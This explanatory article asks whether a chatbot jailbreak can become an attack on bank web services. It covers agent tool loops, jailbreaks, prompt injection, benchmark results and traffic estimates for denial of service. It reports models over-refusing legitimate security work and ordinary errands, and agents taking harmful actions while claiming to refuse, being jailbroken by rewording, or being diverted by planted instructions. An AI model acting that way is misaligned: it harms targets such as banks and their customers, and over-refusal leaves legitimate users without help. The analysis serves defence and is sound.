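# Can a chatbot jailbreak become an attack on outside systems such as a bank's web services?

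## How a chatbot comes to act on outside systems

A chatbot is a program that answers people in ordinary language. Most current chatbots run on a large language model, which writes a reply by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) and adding it to the text. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as those for help breaking into a computer, and companies that build on the models add their own restrictions. A jailbreak is input from the user that gets the model to do something it was trained or instructed to refuse.

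When chatbots could only write, a successful jailbreak produced nothing more than forbidden text. Many chatbots can now also open web pages, run programs and send email. A person who gets past a chatbot's refusals might therefore be able to turn it against outside systems, such as a bank's website, mobile app or payment systems. Whether they can depends mostly on the software around the model.

### One tool call, step by step

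Suppose a customer asks a chatbot when the bank's branch in Bourne, Lincolnshire, opens on Wednesday. A model without outside connections can only answer from its training data, which may be years old, or make up something plausible. To look up the current hours, it needs a tool, which is a function that ordinary software runs when the model requests it.

British banks already have a common format for this information. Open Banking Limited's *Branch Locator API Specification* (2017) sets out how a program can ask a bank for its branches and get back a structured list. (An API, or application programming interface, is an address at which one program can ask another for data or for an action.) With a tool built on that interface, the lookup goes like this:

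1. The deployer, the person or company that runs the chatbot, gives the model a description of the tool: its name, its purpose, and the details a request must contain. Here those are a town and a day.
2. The customer asks the question. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request naming the tool and filling in "Bourne" and "Wednesday".
3. The harness, the software around the model, reads the tool call and checks it against whatever rules the deployer has set. It can refuse. If it doesn't, it contacts the bank's interface.
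4. The bank's server replies with its branch list. The harness picks out the right entry and adds it to the conversation as text.
5. The model reads that text and tells the customer that the branch opens at 9:30 and closes at 4:00. (In the specification's sample data, Wednesday is the one day with a late start.)

Only the third step reaches the bank's systems, and the model takes no part in it. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, says the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives the tool's description and the result, but not its code. The deployer's software usually carries out the call, though Anthropic's servers do so for a few tools, including web search and code execution, and whoever runs the call can also block it.

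Tools vary widely in what they can do. The branch lookup sends one request to one address, so its fan-out (the number of outgoing requests that one tool call triggers) is one. Anthropic also publishes ready-made definitions for tools that operate a browser or run shell commands, which are typed instructions that can start almost any program on a machine. It has trained its models on thousands of successful runs with these tools. A program started from a shell can send requests in a loop, so a single call can have a very large fan-out.

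### From chatbot to agent

Suppose the customer wants a wheelchair-accessible branch near the office that opens on Saturdays, and wants the visit added to a calendar. The model has to request the list of branches, read it, perhaps query a second bank, compare the results and then call a calendar tool. A model that runs in a loop like this, choosing tool calls and reading their results until the task ends, is called an agent.

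*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys et al., 2025) defines the tool-use loop formally. At step $t$, the model $m$ receives a context $C_t$, which contains the conversation so far, the tool descriptions and the earlier results. It returns an output $O_t = m(C_t)$, which can be text, a tool call, or both. A processing function then carries out any tool call and builds the next context, $C_{t+1} = f_{\text{proc}}(O_t, C_t, t)$. The loop ends when a stopping condition is met, such as the model giving a final answer or the step count reaching a maximum.

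In this account the model keeps no memory between steps, so everything that influences its next action is in the context. Anyone who can get text into the context has some chance of steering the agent. But every action passes through $f_{\text{proc}}$, which is conventional code. Bazinska and colleagues point out that this code can restrict which actions the agent may take at each step. They distinguish weaknesses of the model, where text in the context changes its output, from traditional security flaws such as badly managed permissions. A jailbreak exploits a weakness of the model, but the amount of damage that follows often depends on permissions.

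The loop also means that an agent may take many actions before anyone looks at them, whereas in a plain chat someone reads each answer before anything happens in the world.

### Jailbreak and prompt injection

An attacker who puts text into the context can be the user or a third party, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on this basis. In a direct attack, the attacker is the system's primary user. A jailbreak is a direct attack that aims to get around restrictions on the model's output. In an indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or a document, and the user is often the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise describes the instructions as coming from neither the user nor the AI.

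Sources use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" inconsistently. The software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier edition of NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* misclassified jailbreaking as a type of prompt injection, and the 2025 edition still applies "direct prompt injection" to some attacks by the user. It is clearer to use "jailbreak" for attacks by the user and "prompt injection" for attacks by a third party, because the two attackers gain different things. A user who jailbreaks an assistant gets whatever tools their own account offers, while a prompt injector can use someone else's agent, along with that person's logins and files.

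Prompt injection works because a language model has no separate channel for commands and only predicts the next token from all the text so far. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. The article contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. Databases have a proper fix, which is to keep data and commands apart, but David C thinks there may never be an equivalent for language models.

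The planted text needn't look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. In tests with one particular user request, ChatGPT followed the email's planted instructions half the time.

### What a bank exposes, and how it can come to harm

Several of a bank's systems can be reached from the internet. Anyone can load its public website. Its mobile app connects to a back end, the servers that check logins, return balances and accept payment orders. Other firms use separate interfaces, for example to read a customer's accounts for a budgeting app or to start payments with the customer's consent.

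Article 30 of the EU's technical standards, *General obligations for access interfaces*, requires a bank that offers online payment accounts to have at least one interface through which other firms can identify themselves and request data. Later articles, as published on EUR-Lex, require these firms to identify themselves with certificates, which are digital credentials that show who the caller is and what role it holds. A dedicated interface must be as available as the bank's own online banking, and it may be presumed down if five requests in a row get no reply within 30 seconds. When the customer isn't actively asking, a firm may fetch account information only four times in 24 hours, unless the bank and the customer agree to more. A pending EU reform would require banks to provide dedicated, high-performing interfaces, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026).

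Other interfaces carry no customer data. Open Banking Limited's *Open Data API Specifications* cover information about branches, current accounts and business loans, so that outside developers can build apps with it.

A bank's interfaces normally handle heavy traffic. Open Banking Limited recorded 2.81 billion API calls to the UK's nine largest banks and building societies in June 2026, an average of roughly 1,080 a second across the nine. The mean response time for payment requests was 349 milliseconds. A few hundred stray requests would be too small a share of this traffic to stand out.

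One way an attacker can hurt such a system is denial of service, which makes a service unusable by exhausting its capacity. *Understanding Denial-of-Service Attacks*, a guide from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists online banking among the services at risk. If the traffic comes from many machines at once, the attack is called a distributed denial of service, or DDoS. The machines often form a botnet, a group of hijacked devices whose owners usually don't notice. Criminals rent botnets to people who lack the skill to build one.

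Intrusion means gaining access to a system or its data without permission, though NIST's glossary definition also includes failed attempts. An intrusion may take only a few requests, but it requires a stolen login, a credential that gives more access than it should, or a flaw in the software. A flood needs no password, only a large volume of traffic. Attackers sometimes combine the two, and CISA warns that a flood can distract defenders from a second attack on the same network.

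### Four conditions

For a jailbreak to end in either harm, four things must all be true:

1. **The model complies.** It writes the harmful tool calls, at every step where the attack needs one.
2. **A tool can reach the target.** Some piece of software will take the model's output and contact the bank with it.
3. **The action has enough volume or access to do harm.** Volume matters for denial of service, access for intrusion.
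4. **Nobody stops it in time.** The harness, the deployer, the model's provider and the bank all get a chance to.

According to OpenAI, an attack on an agent needs both a "source", which is a way to influence the system, and a "sink", which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. In *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, traces damaging actions to three root causes: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The first two affect what an agent can reach and what it can do there. Too much autonomy means that no person is in a position to intervene.

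An attempt succeeds only if all four conditions hold, so its chance of success is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on. This product can't exceed the chance of any single condition. A perfect jailbreak raises the first factor to one but doesn't change the other three.

If a user completely jailbreaks the branch-hours chatbot, the model will write any tool call the user likes, and the harness will contact the bank. But the only tool fetches public opening hours, one request at a time. It gives no access to accounts, and the number of requests depends on how many calls the harness accepts. If the tool could instead run arbitrary programs with open internet access, the same jailbreak would let the user do much more.

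Deployers therefore have several controls that don't depend on the model's refusals:

- The permission scope is the set of actions, data and destinations that an agent's tools and credentials allow. Deployers often define it with an allowlist, a list of what the agent may do, with everything else refused.
- A rate limit caps how many actions a system accepts in a given time.
- A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts what a program can read, change or connect to. Its egress control, the rules on which outside addresses a program may contact, decides whether the bank is reachable at all.

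NIST advises system designers to assume that a model exposed to malicious people "can and will produce malicious output". David C suggests estimating the worst case by asking what would happen if the attacker could use the model's tools directly. That advice concerns prompt injection, but it applies equally to jailbreaks. OWASP (2026) now ranks excessive agency third among the risks of language-model applications. In the announcement, Michael Bargury, whose security firm Zenity backs the project, describes the job as containing "what a fooled agent can reach before it acts".

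### Three deployments

How many of the four conditions a jailbreak leaves open depends on who controls the harness.

**A text-only chatbot** has no tools and sends no traffic to the bank. Its output goes to the user's screen, and no software uses that output to contact other systems. If jailbroken, it may well write that it has launched an attack, but that statement is only more predicted text. The second condition is therefore not met, even if the first is fully met.

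The text may still help a person carry out an attack by explaining a technique or providing a working program. NIST treats this as a separate category, "misuse enablement". The person then has to run the program on machines and a network connection that the chatbot doesn't supply, so any resulting attack on the bank is a human attack with AI assistance.

A chatbot is text-only as long as nothing acts on its text automatically. Some applications turn a model's output into commands and run them without supervision, which amounts to having a tool even if the builders don't call it one. A chat window that loads images from web addresses in a reply also sends requests to outside servers. NIST lists this as a way to leak private data, but one image request is far too little traffic to flood a server.

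**A hosted assistant or company chatbot with tools** can act on outside systems, but its user doesn't control the harness. Examples are a general assistant that browses the web and a bank's support chatbot with access to account records. Jailbreaking such a system gives the attacker access only to the tools the deployer has connected, within the limits the deployer has set. OpenAI compares such a system to a customer service worker who can hand out refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie to the worker, so it uses separate software to cap the refunds. Providers can also require the user's confirmation before an important action. Anthropic caps the number of loop iterations when tools run on its servers, although the developer can resend the conversation to let the model continue.

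Prompt injection matters most in this deployment, because the agent acts for someone other than the attacker and may hold that person's credentials.

**An agent the attacker runs** removes most of those limits because the attacker is also the deployer, who writes the harness, picks the tools and decides what the harness checks, if anything. The second condition is then met almost automatically for anything the bank exposes to the public internet. If the agent uses a commercial model over the provider's API, the attacker still needs the model to comply, and the provider can refuse requests or close the account. The provider sees the tool calls and any results the harness sends back, but it doesn't carry the traffic to the bank, which leaves from the attacker's own machines.

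Anyone can download an open-weight model and run or alter it without the developer's safeguards, so no provider stands between the user and the model. NIST notes that people with this kind of control can retrain a model to remove its refusals, which makes a jailbreak unnecessary. The bank is then protected only if the agent can't generate enough traffic or find a way in (the third condition), or if someone cuts it off first (the fourth).

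## From a bypassed refusal to a completed action

A jailbreak that works once gives the user one compliant answer, but an attack on a bank would usually take many tool calls, and the model could refuse at any step. It could also comply every time but do the work badly. Researchers who test agents on harmful tasks therefore track both how often the model refuses and how much of the task it completes.

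### How far agents get with harmful tasks

*AgentHarm* (2024), by Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, contains 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including fraud and cybercrime. Easier and harder versions bring the total to 440. Each task requires two to eight tools, usually in a set order because one call depends on the result of another. The tools are fake. For example, the search tool returns a canned list and the email tool sends nothing.

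Most of the "harm score" comes from hand-written checks, such as whether the agent sent money using the right card number. An agent that completes part of a task gets partial credit. Every harmful task has a harmless counterpart. For example, the counterpart to ordering a forged passport is reporting a lost one to a consulate. Comparing performance on the two shows whether a jailbreak damages the agent's abilities.

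The researchers first made each request plainly, then added a jailbreak template they had lightly adapted from earlier work on chatbots. They used the same template on every model.

| Model | Harm score, plain request | Harm score, jailbreak | Refusals, plain request | Refusals, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 72.7% | 48.9% | 13.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.5% | 68.7% | 85.2% | 16.7% |
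| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.7% | 56.1% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 82.2% | 80.5% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

Mistral Large 2 hardly refused even without the jailbreak, so there were almost no refusals to remove. The other three models refused far less once jailbroken, and the two that the researchers compared most closely stayed competent. On the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, the jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9%, against 82% on the harmless counterparts. GPT-4o scored 84.2% on the harmful tasks and 89.9% on the harmless ones. In the passport task, the jailbroken Claude agent opened a page with no contact details, moved on to the next one and then sent the order.

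Weaker models failed through basic mistakes. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, made up details that its tools needed and ran calls in parallel when one depended on another. The tasks are easy by design and the fake tools have none of a real bank's defences, so a high harm score is weak evidence that the same agent would make any progress against a real target.

The gap between complying and succeeding is wider for malicious programs. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), Saha and colleagues found that putting a model inside a coding agent made jailbreaks 1.6 times as successful on average. The jailbreaks succeeded about 75% of the time in projects with several files, but at most a third of the outputs ran unchanged. Some tests now score compliance and working code separately. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes one, MalwareBench, which records whether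 the model refused and then grades the code on four levels, from irrelevant to fully working. Denial of service is one of its six subject areas. The automatic grader agreed with human experts only about 80% of the time, so small differences between models on such tests don't mean much.

The models in the table are long out of date, but newer ones still accept many harmful tasks. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a new open-weight model family, compares four open-weight models on 254 malicious agent tasks. The models fully refused 47% to 62% of all tasks and 58% to 72% of direct requests. Some of the remaining runs still gave the user nothing useful. The K2-Horizon model fully refused 46.9% of the tasks, but 58.3% of its runs stayed below the testers' threshold for actionable help.

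The latest evidence on closed models comes mainly from their developers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5.1 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but it handled harmful requests somewhat worse than they did in single-message chat tests.

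### Refusing in chat, acting as an agent

A model that refuses a request in a chat window may carry it out when it has a browser. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (2024), Kumar, Lau and colleagues tested several models on 100 harmful tasks, both in chat and as browser agents. Most of the browsing took place on mock websites. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the tasks in chat and 74% as an agent.

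The researchers then reworded the requests the agents had refused. After the rewording, the GPT-4o agent attempted 98 of the 100 tasks, and an agent running OpenAI's o1-preview attempted 63. Claude 3 Opus was the most resistant, though its attempts rose from 11 to 40. These figures count attempts in runs limited to ten steps, so they don't show how many attacks were completed.

Kumar and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. The first is that refusal training mostly uses short conversations, whereas an agent's context fills up with web pages and past actions. The second is that the training data may contain few examples of harmful browsing. They tested the first explanation by putting a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens before the chat requests, and only Gemini 1.5 became noticeably more compliant. Length alone is therefore probably not the cause, but the experiment doesn't show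 which other part of the agent's context is.

Some agents apologised but acted anyway. One repeatedly told the user that it couldn't help while it filled in a registration form with a false name. The problem persists in newer models. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 often took harmful actions in a browser before it wrote a refusal. The harness carries out tool calls regardless of the surrounding text, so a test that checks only the final message for a refusal will make such an agent seem safer than it is.

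### Many attempts and many steps

An attacker whose first attempt fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 2% chance and 100 attempts, that gives

$$1 - 0.98^{100} \approx 0.87.$$

So a model that withstands 98% of attempts would still give in at least once in about 87% of such series.

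Long tasks favour the defender. If an agent gets past each of $k$ steps with probability $q$, again independently, it finishes the whole task with probability $q^k$. For 20 steps at 90% each,

$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12.$$

"Getting past" a step can mean that the model didn't refuse, that a filter let the call through, or that the agent made no fatal mistake. Small improvements per step greatly increase the chance of finishing. At 99% per step, the agent would finish about 82% of the time. An attacker can also restart a long task. Ten independent runs with a 12% chance each would include at least one success about 73% of the time.

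A large public contest in March and April 2025 gives some idea of how well repeated attacks work. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their deployers' rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario at least once. The organisers then replayed 4,700 of the strongest attacks against 19 models. After a single query, models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and most failed in nearly all of them within 10 to 100 queries.

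Those replayed attacks had already worked on some model, so an attacker starting from scratch would probably do worse. Many of the scenarios end with a single harmful action, such as disclosing another patient's medical record, so they are better evidence about repeated attempts than about long operations.

Real attempts aren't independent, which can make the 87% figure badly wrong. Suppose 2% of attack texts always work on a model and the rest never do. The average success rate is still 2%, but someone who sends one randomly chosen text 100 times has only a 2% chance of succeeding. Someone who changes the text after each failure could do much better, perhaps even better than 87%.

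A small test by Andriushchenko and colleagues suggests this kind of clustering. With the jailbreak, GPT-4o's harm score averaged 70.7% on single tries and 83.7% when they kept the best of five. If each try had an independent 70.7% chance of full success, at least one of five would succeed about 99.8% of the time. The comparison is rough because the score gives partial credit, but some tasks evidently stayed hard across repeated tries.

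Attackers also differ in skill, and they copy attacks that work. In the 2025 contest, attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer often shared weaknesses. If a deployer adds a second model as a check, the same text may get past both, so multiplying their failure rates may understate the chance that both fail. A provider that notices failed attempts may also ban the account.

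Steps within a task are also linked, because the text that persuaded the model at the first step is normally still in its context at the second. In the extreme case, the 90% chance applies to a single decision at the start, so the whole task succeeds 90% of the time instead of 12%. Agents can also recover from some failures, for example by correcting a file name after an error message. But some agents refuse only after several tool calls, when the purpose of the task has become clearer.

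### Whether better models resist better

Bazinska and colleagues compared models on their own by freezing mock agents at a single step and measuring what an attack could make the model write next. They built ten agents, each with three levels of defence, and collected 194,331 attacks from people playing a game in which they tried to subvert the agents. They kept the 210 attacks that worked best and ran them on 34 models, repeating each test five times.

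Their vulnerability score is an average over the set $\mathcal{T}$ of agent and defence pairs:

$$V = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal{T}}\frac{1}{|A_i|}\sum_{a\in A_i}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}s_k(a,i)$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of attacks on pair $i$, $N$ is the number of repeats, and $s_k(a,i)$ measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how close the model's output came to what the attacker wanted.

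Larger models were no safer than smaller ones from the same family when reasoning was off, and only modestly safer when it was on. Reasoning, where the model writes out intermediate working before it answers, made most models harder to subvert, though not the very smallest. That contradicts the results of the 2025 contest, where reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and OpenAI's o3-mini hardly at all. Bazinska and colleagues tested more models with reasoning on and off, so their result probably deserves more weight.

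Their ranking may have inflated the score of the top model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The players attacked only seven models, all of them older, so nobody had tuned an attack to Haiku 4.5. However, the ranking changed little when the researchers selected the attacks differently.

A model's general capability doesn't reliably predict its security. Bazinska and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be more secure, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Their test covers one step at a time. They argue that a model that is weak at single steps will also be weak over many. That seems right, but a good single-step score doesn't show that a model will notice where a long task is heading.

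### Tasks made of ordinary steps

Agents can most easily refuse a request when it is openly malicious. In 53 of Kumar and colleagues' 100 tasks, the harm lay in a series of clicks and page visits, most of them harmless on their own. Helping someone log in is harmless, for example, unless it involves repeatedly guessing the password to another person's account. Agents running o1, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 refused most requests for harmful text, and most of their failures to refuse came from these interactive tasks.

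The same difficulty would arise with a bank. Customers routinely load the login page, fill in the form and read error messages. Those actions become an attack because of their purpose, their number or the lack of permission, and the model often has no evidence about any of these. The bank's own security team and a thief could use identical words to ask the model to test the login page. If the model refused every series of actions that somebody could misuse, it would be useless to ordinary customers.

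*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gave harmless-looking instructions to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Agents that wrap a model in extra planning software went ahead with about 95% or more of the tasks, regardless of the underlying model's safety training. Claude models that operated the computer directly went ahead much less often. The figures are somewhat inflated because a task counts if the agent proceeded in any of three runs.

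One remedy is for the model to ask early what the work is for. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the end goal sooner than earlier models, for instance by asking about a program's purpose before starting work on it. But users can lie in reply, and according to the September system card, Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of permission somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

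Attacks spread over several messages have had less testing. AgentHarm used only one user message per task. The *K2-Horizon* comparison includes just 20 tasks that escalate over several rounds, and its report warns against using them to rank models because their scoring hardly depends on which model is being tested.

### Turning someone else's agent

Prompt injection requires no openly malicious request, because the outsider only has to divert an agent from its user's legitimate job. For a bank, the exposed agents would be those used by its staff, suppliers and customers. An employee's AI assistant that reads incoming email might hold logins to internal systems that an outsider can't reach from the public website.

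In the 2025 contest, direct attacks by the user succeeded in 5.7% of sessions and indirect ones in 27.1%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, at 4.2% for direct attacks and 36.8% for indirect ones. That comparison matters more to anyone worried about what agents do rather than what they write. However, participants chose which scenarios to attack and how, so this was not a controlled experiment.

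*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest that focused on injection. In each of its 41 scenarios, an attacker controls one item that the agent reads, such as an email or a code comment. In most of them, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and left no sign of it in its final reply, the only part that many users read. In one scenario, the attacker tries to make the agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

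The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 39% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.5 and would almost certainly succeed against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results, so these percentages don't show how likely any particular attacker is to succeed.

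Unlike a real outsider, participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. They also turned reasoning off for most models, which may have made those models easier to fool. The scenarios, models and scoring differ from those of 2025, so the lower rates don't prove that agents have become safer.

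Anthropic's own reports do suggest progress. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind both contests. By September it described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external test of the same kind.

An outsider can also plant a tool instead of an instruction. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines harmful code inside tools that people download from public listings and connect to their agents. Such a tool gets the agent's access to files on the user's device, including any stored passwords. The model only has to pick the tool for an ordinary job, so refusing every harmful request wouldn't prevent the attack. Some agent designs limit the damage even if an outsider fools the model.

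### Safeguards that act on the conversation

Refusal training changes the model itself. Typically, people or another model rate sample answers, and further training makes the highly rated ones, including refusals of harmful requests, more likely. The browser tests showed that what the model learns from chats carries over only partly to agents.

A deployer can add a few lines of text instructing the model to refuse harmful tasks. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tried this against their jailbreak, GPT-4o's harm score fell from 72.7% to 9.5% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 68.7% to 29.4%, while Mistral Large 2's barely changed. However, they had developed the jailbreak without the instruction in place, and they suspected that a template written with it in mind would work better.

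Providers can also use classifiers, separate programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden. Input classifiers check the text going into the model, and output classifiers check the text coming out. Because a classifier has only this narrow task, a provider can retrain it on a new jailbreak without changing the main model. The classifier also doesn't depend on the main model to recognise a harmful request.

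SC Media reported in June 2026 that Anthropic uses a two-stage system to protect Claude Fable against misuse for hacking. The first stage looks for signs of misuse in the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The second stage is a classifier. Anthropic trained the system's classifiers partly on attacks generated by its own automated testers. The system blocks a suspicious request or passes it to a less powerful model.

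After the US government imposed export controls over a jailbreak of the model, Anthropic added another classifier. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that it stops that technique in more than 99% of cases. This is a strong result against one known technique, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would stop a new one. An attacker making 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating the same technique should gain an attacker much less than that, because a classifier that recognises it once will probably recognise it again.

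In September, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This finding covers the attacks its testers tried, and new ones may be discovered later.

### When safeguards refuse legitimate security work

Defenders and attackers often need the same help. A bank's security staff look for flaws in the bank's own code and write programs that test whether its systems can handle heavy load. Without context, a classifier may be unable to tell this work from preparation for an attack.

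Most people who ask about security are presumably honest, so even a classifier with a small error rate can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose that one security request in 1,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. Out of 100,000 requests, it would block 99 malicious ones and 999 legitimate ones. These numbers are invented, but the same problem affects any classifier meant to detect something rare.

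Developers have accepted that their safeguards will block some legitimate work. In Anthropic's coding tests on cybersecurity, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it also wrongly refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic set Fable 5.1's classifiers cautiously because the model is better at hacking, and says they will keep blocking some harmless work. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but more than Opus 5's. Fable 5.1 does let any user search source code for vulnerabilities, which defenders constantly need to do.

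Measured rates of false refusal depend heavily on which harmless tasks the testers choose. In the *K2-Horizon* comparison, the Chinese model Kimi K3 refused none of 57 harmless tasks. In *Multimodal-SEA* (2026), a benchmark on social engineering (deceiving people into helping an attacker), the same model refused about 15% of 84 legitimate requests, even after confirmation that they were genuine. Claude Opus 5 refused 32% and MiniMax-M3, another Chinese model, refused 51%. Neither benchmark measures security work specifically. Models can also refuse ordinary errands. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform*, GPT-5.2 declined a user's request to create an account.

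Checking who the user is avoids some of this guesswork, because an AI company can then consider evidence that a classifier reading only the conversation doesn't have. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial security work can apply for the less restricted Mythos version through a verification programme. A bank's security team could get help that Fable would refuse, but anyone who stole that team's login might get it too.

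## How much traffic an agent can send

Suppose a jailbreak works completely, and the agent has a tool that can reach the bank. To make the bank's website or app unusable, the agent must still send requests faster than the bank can answer them. Three numbers are enough for a rough estimate of its rate:

$$R = \frac{N \times k}{t}$$

Here $R$ is the number of requests per second, $N$ is the number of agent sessions running in parallel, $k$ is the fan-out (the number of requests that one tool call triggers), and $t$ is the time in seconds from one tool call to the next. This time includes the model writing the call, the harness running it, and the model reading the result.

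If a tool call takes five seconds, the formula gives these rates:

| Sessions ($N$) | Fan-out ($k$) | Requests per second ($R$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 200 |
| 1 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |

A person clicking around the bank's website could easily send requests faster than the single session in the first row. The third row also has only one session, but that session sends five times as much traffic as a thousand sessions that each make one request per call.

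The branch lookup sends one request per call, while a program started from a shell can send thousands. A browser tool sends perhaps dozens for each page it opens, because the browser also fetches the page's images and scripts.

Adding sessions costs more money, whereas increasing the fan-out costs almost nothing. If each tool call used one cent's worth of model time (an invented price), a thousand sessions with a fan-out of one would send 200 requests a second and cost \$7,200 an hour. One session with a fan-out of 5,000 would send 1,000 requests a second and cost \$7.20 an hour. Anyone trying to limit the damage an agent can do should therefore look at the fan-out first.

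The formula gives only an average rate. A program with 5,000 requests to make might send them all in the first second and none in the next four. The formula also assumes that the requests stop when the tool call ends. If the agent starts a program that keeps running in the background, the rate depends on the program and the machine's internet connection, and no longer on the speed of the model. An agent that can start other agents can also raise $N$ by itself.

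### Comparison with real DDoS attacks

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for more than a fifth of the web, regularly publishes counts of the attacks it blocks. It divides them into network-layer attacks, which send raw data to fill up a connection or overwhelm network equipment, and HTTP attacks, which send the sort of requests a browser makes. Most agent tools would produce HTTP traffic.

In the third quarter of 2026, Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks and 14.4 trillion HTTP requests that were part of attacks (Cloudflare, 2026). Those requests averaged about 1.8 million a second across all the targets on its network.

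In its report on the first half of the year, Cloudflare (2026) calls a single attack "hyper-volumetric" if it exceeds one million requests a second or one terabit (a trillion bits) of data a second. A thousand sessions with a fan-out of 5,000 would just reach the request threshold. With a fan-out of one, it would take five million sessions.

The largest attacks go far beyond that. The record attack in Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* reached 31.4 terabits a second. In the same quarter, Cloudflare saw HTTP floods of more than 200 million requests a second from the Aisuru-Kimwolf botnet. To match those floods, an attacker would need a billion agent sessions making one request per call, or 200,000 sessions with a fan-out of 5,000.

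The botnet's strength came from its number of machines. Yoachimik and Pacheco, in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, estimate that Aisuru had one to four million infected devices. If all of them had taken part, each would have needed to send only 50 to 200 requests a second. An agent with a shell tool could easily exceed that rate, but the botnet's operator had at least a million devices.

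Most attacks are much smaller than the records. In the third quarter of 2026, 98% of the network-layer attacks that Cloudflare blocked stayed below one gigabit (a billion bits) a second, and 96% ended within ten minutes. According to its report on the first half of the year, a tenth of a gigabit a second is enough to overwhelm a server or website. Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger of small ones. But the figure seems plausible for a single ordinary server without protection, because its connection is limited.

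That figure can be roughly converted to requests per second for comparison with the rates in the table. Cloudflare blocked 95.1 petabytes of HTTP attack traffic in the third quarter, an average of about 6,600 bytes per request. At that size, a tenth of a gigabit a second is around 1,900 requests a second. Two agent sessions with a fan-out of 5,000 would slightly exceed that rate, while a thousand sessions with a fan-out of one would reach about a tenth of it. Attack requests vary greatly in size, so this estimate is only good to within an order of magnitude. But it suggests that a handful of poorly limited agents could take down a small website, even though they would send far less traffic than a record attack.

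A large bank is a harder target than a small website. Systems that serve the public need room for peaks, such as payday. Banks' open-banking interfaces for customer data also turn away callers without a valid certificate, and large organisations commonly filter out floods of requests before they reach their servers. The UK's nine largest banks and building societies received about 1,080 open-banking calls a second in June 2026, an average of 120 each. An extra 200 requests a second would nearly triple the average bank's load on those interfaces, and an extra 1,000 would multiply it by about nine. However, the average load doesn't show how much traffic a bank can handle.

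A thousand requests a second are much easier to block when they come from one machine than when they come from a million homes, because the bank can refuse that machine's address without turning away any customers.

### Requests that cost the server more

The number of requests can be a poor measure of the load on a server, because some requests take far more work than others. A bank's home page is the same for everybody, so a server can store a finished copy and send it almost instantly, but a search through several years of transactions requires new database work each time.

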